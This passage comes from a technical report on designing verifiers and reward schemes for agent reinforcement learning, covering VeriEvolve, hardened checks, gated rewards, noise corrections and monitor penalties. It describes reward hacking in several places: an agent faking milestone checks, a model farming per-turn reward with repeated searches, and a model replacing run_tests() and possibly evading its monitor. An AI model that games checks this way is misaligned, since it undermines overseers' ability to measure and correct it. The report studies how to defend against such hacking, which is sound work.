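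Across the 30 tasks, the evaluators agreed with the benchmark's verifiers on all 141 states created in this way. Claude wrote both the states and the evaluators, so the states could leave out the same cases that the evaluators overlook.

Next, agents attempt the tasks while another model uses the evaluator's score to revise their prompts. The agents' weights do not change. The weaker agent, GLM-5.2, went from solving 6 tasks to solving 18, and Claude went from 27 to 30. Each agent had only one such run, and no comparison run allowed the same number of attempts without the evaluator, so repeated attempts may explain part of the gain.

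The evaluators accepted 21 of GLM-5.2's final results, three of which were wrong. For one of the three, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in every empty folder. The evaluator checked only five of the eight empty folders, and GLM-5.2 left placeholders out of exactly the other three. Checking five was enough to reject the near miss meant to test this requirement, because that near miss had no placeholders at all.

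To repair such a gap, VeriEvolve compares the weak agent's result with a correct result from the strong agent. It groups the differences and keeps only those that matter under the instruction. For each remaining difference, it creates a pair of test states that are identical except that one contains the error. Here, six paired states led to three more lines of code.

The new evaluator replaces the old one only if it

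- accepts the strong agent's result,
- rejects every wrong result that earlier versions accepted,
- keeps the same verdict on all earlier test states, and
- classifies the new pairs correctly.

These conditions stop a repair from reopening an old gap. The method removed all three false positives. GLM-5.2 then solved the folder task but not the other two, in which the evaluators had failed to detect a missing line break and a missing code correction.

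Li and colleagues also tested the original evaluators on 258 states that the agents had produced during the search, of which only 122 were distinct.

| States | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 258 | 48 | 3 | 17 | 190 |
| The 122 distinct ones | 41 | 3 | 6 | 72 |
| The 60 final ones | 48 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Across all 258 states, the evaluators accepted only 1.6% of the wrong ones. This rate makes the evaluators look more reliable than they are, because 71 of the states lacked required output files and a simple existence check would have rejected them. The evaluators accepted three of the 12 wrong final results. False positives collect among final results because the search stops when the evaluator accepts a result. Of the 17 false negatives, 16 were Claude's, and they led it to run extra rounds on tasks it had already solved.

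Li and colleagues could not usefully test the repaired evaluators on this collection because only two suitable states remained for the three tasks, so it is unclear whether the repairs made the evaluators reject correct results more often.

The method also depends on the benchmark's verifiers, which identified the false positives and confirmed that the strong agent's results were correct. Without them, one could flag every accepted result that differs from the strong agent's, but this would have flagged 10 of the 18 correct results along with all three errors. Background software can also distort the comparison. In one run, a file-synchronisation program duplicated a folder, and VeriEvolve added a rule against the extra folder as if the agent had made it.

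### The data report with hardened checks

The three checks from the data report could take the following form.

| Original check | Hardened form | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The output file exists | The trainer reads one revenue figure for each month and recomputes it from the agent's cleaned records | Figures that agree with wrongly cleaned records |
| The log contains "completed" | The trainer ignores the log, compares the cleaned records with the correct set, and confirms that the original files are unchanged | Errors in columns that the comparison leaves out |
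| The script exits with code 0 | The trainer runs the script in a new container on secret sales data and requires exit code 0 and correct monthly figures | Mistakes that the secret data do not trigger |

The three-line script now earns no reward. An agent could still pass the first check by inventing one sale for each month, saving these six sales as its "cleaned records" and reporting their amounts. Requiring the records to pass the second check before the first prevents this.

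If fakes earn nothing, pure faking never has a higher expected reward than honest work. This holds even if the agent can still fake one check, because it then earns 0.1, no more than an honest failure.

The second check requires the agent to save its cleaned records in an agreed place, so the instruction has to include this requirement. Without it, an agent could clean the records only in memory and get no credit. The third check can reject a correct script that expects the data in a particular folder. It should return "unknown" if the container doesn't start.

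### What stricter checks cost

Several studies measure how much correct work hardened checks reject. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment on 77 tasks, the pass rate after hardening fell from 76.1% to 65.2% for honest attempts and from 39.2% to 16.7% for attacks without hints. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test of the program's intermediate calculations to stop agents from faking success, but the test also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method.

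Testing each repair reduces this loss. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Claude Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal Bench fell from 93.1% to 91.2% with all three safeguards, and to 71.2% without them. Attackers that could read the code succeeded slightly less often against the unchecked repairs, in 57.5% of attempts compared with 63.1% against the safeguarded ones. Even with the safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% on a set of automatically generated training tasks.

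Testing a repaired check against one correct solution is not enough. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested repairs only against the reference solution, and the final verifier rejected every honest submission because it blocked a standard code-loading method that the reference didn't use. After they relaxed two defences, honest pass rates returned to 92–98% and the known attacks still failed, so blocking those attacks had not required rejecting honest submissions.

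Developers can easily overlook false negatives because they look like an agent's mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in its verifiers. Of these, 24 caused the verifiers to reject correct work and two caused them to accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model.

A ten-second test that runs after every step adds almost 11 minutes to a 64-step rollout (own calculation). The trainer can reduce this time by running the test only when the relevant files change. If training doesn't need the verdict during the rollout, the trainer can also store the evidence and judge it later, as Gao does.

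Writing the checks also takes time and money. Li and colleagues cite several hours of expert work for each MCPMark task and its verifier. STAGE-Claw's automated process takes one to two hours and costs $35 to $40 per accepted task. At that price, TMax's roughly 14,400 environments would cost more than $500,000 (own calculation). Each task may also need several milestone checks.

Hardening can also remove the partial credit that milestones are meant to provide. The third hardened check in the data report is almost as demanding as the hidden test, so it will seldom pass when the whole task fails. In a group of eight failed rollouts, it would usually give all eight a score of zero.

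## How can the reward be built so that a wrong check costs little?

Even hardened checks sometimes pass when the agent has not done the work. Suppose the three-line script still passes all three checks in the data report, and the hidden test is always right. With the original reward, the script earns 0.3, an honest failure 0.1 and a correct report 1.3. Several reward designs can remove the 0.2 gap between the script and the honest failure, but each has a drawback.

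### Zeroing the final potential

As shown earlier, setting the final potential to zero preserves the optimal policy no matter how wrong the checks are. The script and the honest failure then both earn 0, and a correct report earns 1.

The designer loses all partial credit. For a trainer that scores whole rollouts, as GRPO does, the milestone checks no longer have any effect.

False milestones still matter if the trainer credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. With γ = 1, an action taken in state s receives the outcome reward minus Φ̂(s). In a failed rollout, faking the three checks from the starting state receives 0, but every later action receives −0.3 because Φ̂ is 0.3 by then. The fake isn't rewarded, but the credit for later actions becomes less accurate.

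### Running the checks again at the end

A designer who wants to keep partial credit can rerun every check in the final state and withdraw credit for any that no longer pass. An agent then loses its 0.1 if it cleans the records and later overwrites them with the raw data, or if it creates an empty output file and later deletes it.

The three-line script keeps all its reward after a final re-check, because its empty file still exists, the log still contains "completed", and the script still exits with code 0. The re-check removes credit only for signs that have vanished.

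The re-check is more useful if the trainer replaces the surface checks with hardened ones for it. The script would then lose its 0.3, though because of the better check rather than the repetition. A hardened check may be slow, but running it once delays the rollout far less than running it after every step. Testing in a second copy of the environment can reduce the delay further. Cui and colleagues measured an average of about two seconds of extra waiting over 9,600 rollouts.

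The withdrawal also has to apply to the action that earned the credit. In SWE-MILE, most of a later loss falls on the action that causes the loss. A trainer that computes rewards after the rollout can avoid this by deleting the original bonus instead of subtracting it from the last step. Nobody appears to have tested a final re-check separately from other changes.

### Keeping the milestone weights small

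By the break-even formula from the second section, honest work with a success rate of p earns more reward than pure faking if the gap between fake and honest partial credit is below p/(1 − p). At a success rate of 5%, the gap must stay below 0.053. In the data report, an honest failure keeps one of the three milestones, so the gap is the credit for two checks, and each check can be worth about 0.026. At a success rate of 0.2%, each check can be worth only 0.001 (own calculation).

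A milestone reward that looks small beside the reward for success can therefore still be too large. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to repair software. The agent received 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for submitting no changes and −2 for never submitting. It also received up to 0.4 each turn for a well-formed action, a successful tool call and the choice of tool.

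A rollout could last 15 turns, so an agent that ran harmless commands until the limit could earn 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4. An agent that submitted a failing patch after eight turns earned at most 3.2. The model solved only 0.2% of tasks before this training, so the reward of 10 for success added only about 0.02 per attempt on average (own calculation). During training, the model learned to repeat a text-search command until it ran out of turns, and the total reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

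Small weights on progress checks still leave a little reward for faking progress after a failure, and they don't help when GRPO standardises the rewards of a group in which every rollout fails.

### Paying milestones only after success

Sun and colleagues' remedy is *gated reward accumulation* (G-RA). The trainer adds the smaller rewards only if a more important reward passes a threshold, the *gate*. They compared it with simply adding all the rewards, and measured the results on SWE-bench Verified:

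| Training | Agent submitted | Submitted with changes | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Rewards added, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the model did not get better at repairing software. At step 75, about three quarters of its submissions contained no changes (own calculation). The model had mainly learned to avoid the penalty for not submitting.

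Sun and colleagues report that their main gate opened for any submission that changed the code, whether or not the patch worked, which makes it a surface check. An equivalent gate for the data report would release the milestone credit whenever the output file exists, so the three-line script would still earn 0.3.

Without a gate, the model collapsed after about 75 steps. It improved more slowly with a gate that opened only when the patch passed the tests than with one that opened on any submission. The strict gate almost never opened for this model, so the model learned almost entirely from the outcome reward.

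If the hidden test controls the gate in the data report, the script earns 0 and a correct report still earns 1.3. An agent that makes an honest attempt but fails also earns 0, even if it cleaned all the records.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, a method for training models on mathematics problems. DIVER gives a bonus to solutions that differ from the other attempts in the group, but only if they are correct. It also caps the bonus and reduces its weight during training.

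When the researchers gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, test accuracy fell sharply and answers became much longer, because long answers scored as more varied. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. When only correct answers received the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3% to 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, depending on the measure of variety, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO without the bonus.

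This is also evidence about the final potential, though it is indirect because variety is not a milestone and DIVER's models answer in a single turn. Hu, Zhang and colleagues' formula for a whole answer keeps the final potential, which differs between answers. The bonus is therefore not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, although they claim that defining it as a difference in potential ensures this. The failure matches what the theory predicts when the final potential is kept and is easier to raise than the outcome reward.

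A gated bonus can still teach something that the outcome reward does not. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that judges long answers and can use tools to look for evidence. The model earns a bonus for using tools only if its final judgement is correct. It searched too much when the bonus had no such condition, and too little when trained on the outcome reward alone.

### What gating gives up

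Milestones are most useful when every rollout in a group fails, but a strict gate withholds the milestone reward in those groups. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and the trainer uses groups of eight. All eight rollouts fail in 66% of groups. In another 28%, one rollout succeeds, and its GRPO advantage is the same with or without the bonus. Gated milestones can change the advantages only in the remaining 6%, where at least two rollouts succeed (own calculation).

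In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on small budgets, Verma (2026) recommends starting with supervised examples, adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and adding a gate on correctness only when the model begins to exploit a reward with several parts. This order lets the agent earn milestone credit while it still fails almost everything, but until the gate is added, the agent can also earn credit for false milestones.

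In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use the opposite gate. When a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures, VeriGate uses the outcome reward alone. If every rollout fails, it switches to a second model's scores for individual reasoning steps. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Before training, between 42% and 83% of problems earned no reward in any attempt, depending on the model and problem set. VeriGate raised average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

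In the data report, this rule would remove the benefit of faking a milestone in any group with at least one success. Milestones would affect the reward only in groups where all eight attempts fail, which make up 66% of groups at a success rate of 5% and 0.4% at a success rate of 50% (own calculation). If only one of those eight attempts faked a milestone, it would still receive a large positive advantage, so an agent could learn to fake on tasks it never solves.

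Agrawal and colleagues argue that their method is harder to exploit because it compares scores within a group, so a trick that raises every score equally gains nothing. This comparison does not help against a trick that only one rollout uses. They also found that the step scores matched correctness less well on harder problems, where the trainer most often has to rely on them.

### Correcting for known error rates

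If a developer knows how often a check is wrong, the trainer can adjust the reward so that the errors cancel on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such corrections. The *backward correction* changes the reward to

(verdict − FPR) / J,

where the verdict is 1 or 0, and FPR (the false-positive rate) and J have the same meaning as in the section on training.

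The log check in that section had a false positive rate of 20% and a J of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1, the corrected reward is 0.114 when the check fires and −0.029 when it does not. A script that cleaned the records then earns 0.1 on average, while a script that did not clean them averages 0 (own calculation).

These averages hold only if the errors are random. An agent that always writes "completed" without cleaning anything earns 0.114 each time, more than the uncorrected bonus of 0.1. If agents learn to write "completed" in 90% of the rollouts where they have not cleaned the records, and the trainer still assumes 20%, a script that did not clean the records earns 0.1 on average, the same as one that did (own calculation).

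The *forward correction* changes the weight of each rollout in the training update and leaves the reward unchanged. An accepted rollout gets a weight equal to the false-negative rate, and a rejected one gets that rate minus 1. For the log check, whose false-negative rate is 10%, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Scripts that cleaned the records then average a weight of 0, and the others average −0.7. The update therefore works mainly by making failures less likely, and on average it points in the same direction as an update from a perfect check. The correction requires only the false-negative rate, but a script that always triggers the check still gets a positive weight.

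Neither correction affects a simple yes-or-no reward if the trainer standardises rewards within the group, as ordinary GRPO does, because both only shift or stretch the rewards and standardisation undoes this. Cai and colleagues therefore use a fixed or slowly changing scale. When a milestone bonus is added to an outcome reward, the backward correction does affect the group comparison, but it increases the reward for faking the milestone. The shift cancels, while the extra reward when the check fires grows from 0.1 to 0.143 (own calculation).

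There is good evidence that the backward and forward corrections help when a check's errors are random. Cai and colleagues flipped verdicts in mathematics training so that the check accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. Both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to the results of training with perfect rewards. The backward correction did worse when the trainer overestimated the error rates, because this makes J smaller and dividing by a smaller J magnifies every reward. The forward correction was much less sensitive to overestimation.

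In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5% or 45%, depending on how the answer was written, while the false-positive rate stayed at 20%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction, and 31.9% with the forward correction.

In the test with real errors, a small language model rechecked a sample of rejected answers during training to estimate the false-negative rate. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. None of these tests included a false positive that the model being trained could trigger at will. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that bias remains when the errors depend on an answer's style, and they advise combining the correction with better checks in that case.

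### Penalising or discarding detected fakes

Sometimes a developer can detect a fake only after the rollout, for example with a second model or a slow audit. The trainer can then subtract a penalty from the rollout's reward or exclude the rollout from the update.

Suppose an audit flags a share d of the rollouts that fake all three checks and never flags an honest one. If each flagged rollout receives a penalty of 1, faking after a failure earns 0.3 − d on average, compared with 0.1 for an honest failure. The penalty removes the incentive to fake if the audit catches more than 20% of the fakes. If the audit also flags a share f of honest failures, d − f must exceed 0.2.

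Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the requirement stricter. Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail without faking and one fakes. The fake's advantage is +2.65 if the audit misses it and −2.65 if the audit catches it, however large the penalty is. So the audit has to catch more than half of these lone fakes before training discourages them on average (own calculation).

Discarding caught fakes is weaker because they then have no effect on training, while each missed fake still earns 0.3. If the audit catches 90% of fakes, training reinforces the remaining 10% and nothing discourages faking.

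*Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems whose grader called a function named run_tests(). The model could replace this function with its own version. It did so in only 0.09% of its answers before training, and nobody told it about the loophole. In every training run without protection, the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models exploited it 79% of the time.

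With a monitor that was always right, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution kept exploitation at about 0%, and discarding flagged answers kept it at 0.9%. The small rise under discarding was unexpected because no exploit contributed to training. The researchers point out that the model kept replacing the function in answers that were correct anyway. The monitor did not flag these answers, so training could still reinforce the behavior.

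Less accurate monitors gave mixed results. With a monitor made by flipping 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts, penalties left an average exploitation rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned the exploit. Across all the monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. At the same monitor accuracy, discarding reduced programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did, because it does not punish honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake.

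A language model used as a monitor during training was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. Penalizing the rollouts it flagged still kept the model being trained from learning the exploit, but considerably reduced that model's programming ability. When the trainer discarded the flagged rollouts instead, the model learned the exploit in two of three runs.

Each approach also failed in a different way. In one run, the trainer discarded more than half of the rollouts, so the few exploits that the monitor missed dominated the update. In another, the penalty was too small, so exploits still earned at least as much on average as ordinary failures. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the runs that learned the exploit. The model may have learned to evade the monitor, but the number of runs is small.

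A penalty can also target the tricks that agents use against milestone checks. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model judges whether an agent has reached certain steps, such as repeatedly trying to fix an error. An agent could mislead this judge by running the same test command several times. The system therefore uses fixed rules to detect repeated or useless commands. Each step scores −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't gain reward from these rules, though it could still find a trick they don't cover.

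### Combining the designs

The table compares average rewards in the data report when honest attempts succeed 10% of the time (own calculation).

| Reward design | Fake only | Honest only | Honest, then fake on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, 0.1 per check | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Final potential set to zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same checks run again at the end | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
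| Hardened checks run at the end | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 per check | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Milestones paid only if the hidden test passes | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Penalty of 1, audit catches half the fakes | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.05 |

A developer can either set the final potential to zero or gate on the hidden test. Each removes the reward for faking in failed rollouts, so one is enough. A developer who needs a signal from those rollouts can instead use small weights, run hardened checks at the end, and penalise the fakes that a further audit finds. The small weights help only if the trainer does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Once the agent succeeds regularly, the developer can switch to a gate.

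Gradient correction works well with hardened checks because their remaining errors are more likely to be random, but the developer has to keep measuring the error rates. Auditing a random sample of rollouts can provide both these rates and the cases to penalise. If the audit detects every fake in its sample, auditing a quarter of the rollouts is enough to meet the 20% condition in the data report, but not the 50% condition that applies when GRPO standardises the rewards.

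Zeroing the final potential, small weights and gating all rely on the hidden test. If that test accepted an empty report, the three-line script would earn 1 with a final potential of zero, 1.03 with small weights and 1.3 with the gate, because the gate would also release the milestone credit. VeriGate would also treat the script as a success. Running hardened milestone checks at the end would remove the 0.3 of milestone credit but not the 1 for passing the hidden test. The audits described earlier show that a developer can't assume the outcome check is sound.

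Penalties and discarding can work even when the outcome check is wrong, as long as the audit does not have the same weakness. In *Steering RL Training*, the loophole was in the outcome check, and a penalty equal to the outcome reward was enough to cancel the reward from the exploit. For the three-line script, a penalty of 1 would still leave the 0.3 in milestone credit, so the developer would have to withdraw that credit too or set the penalty above 1.3.
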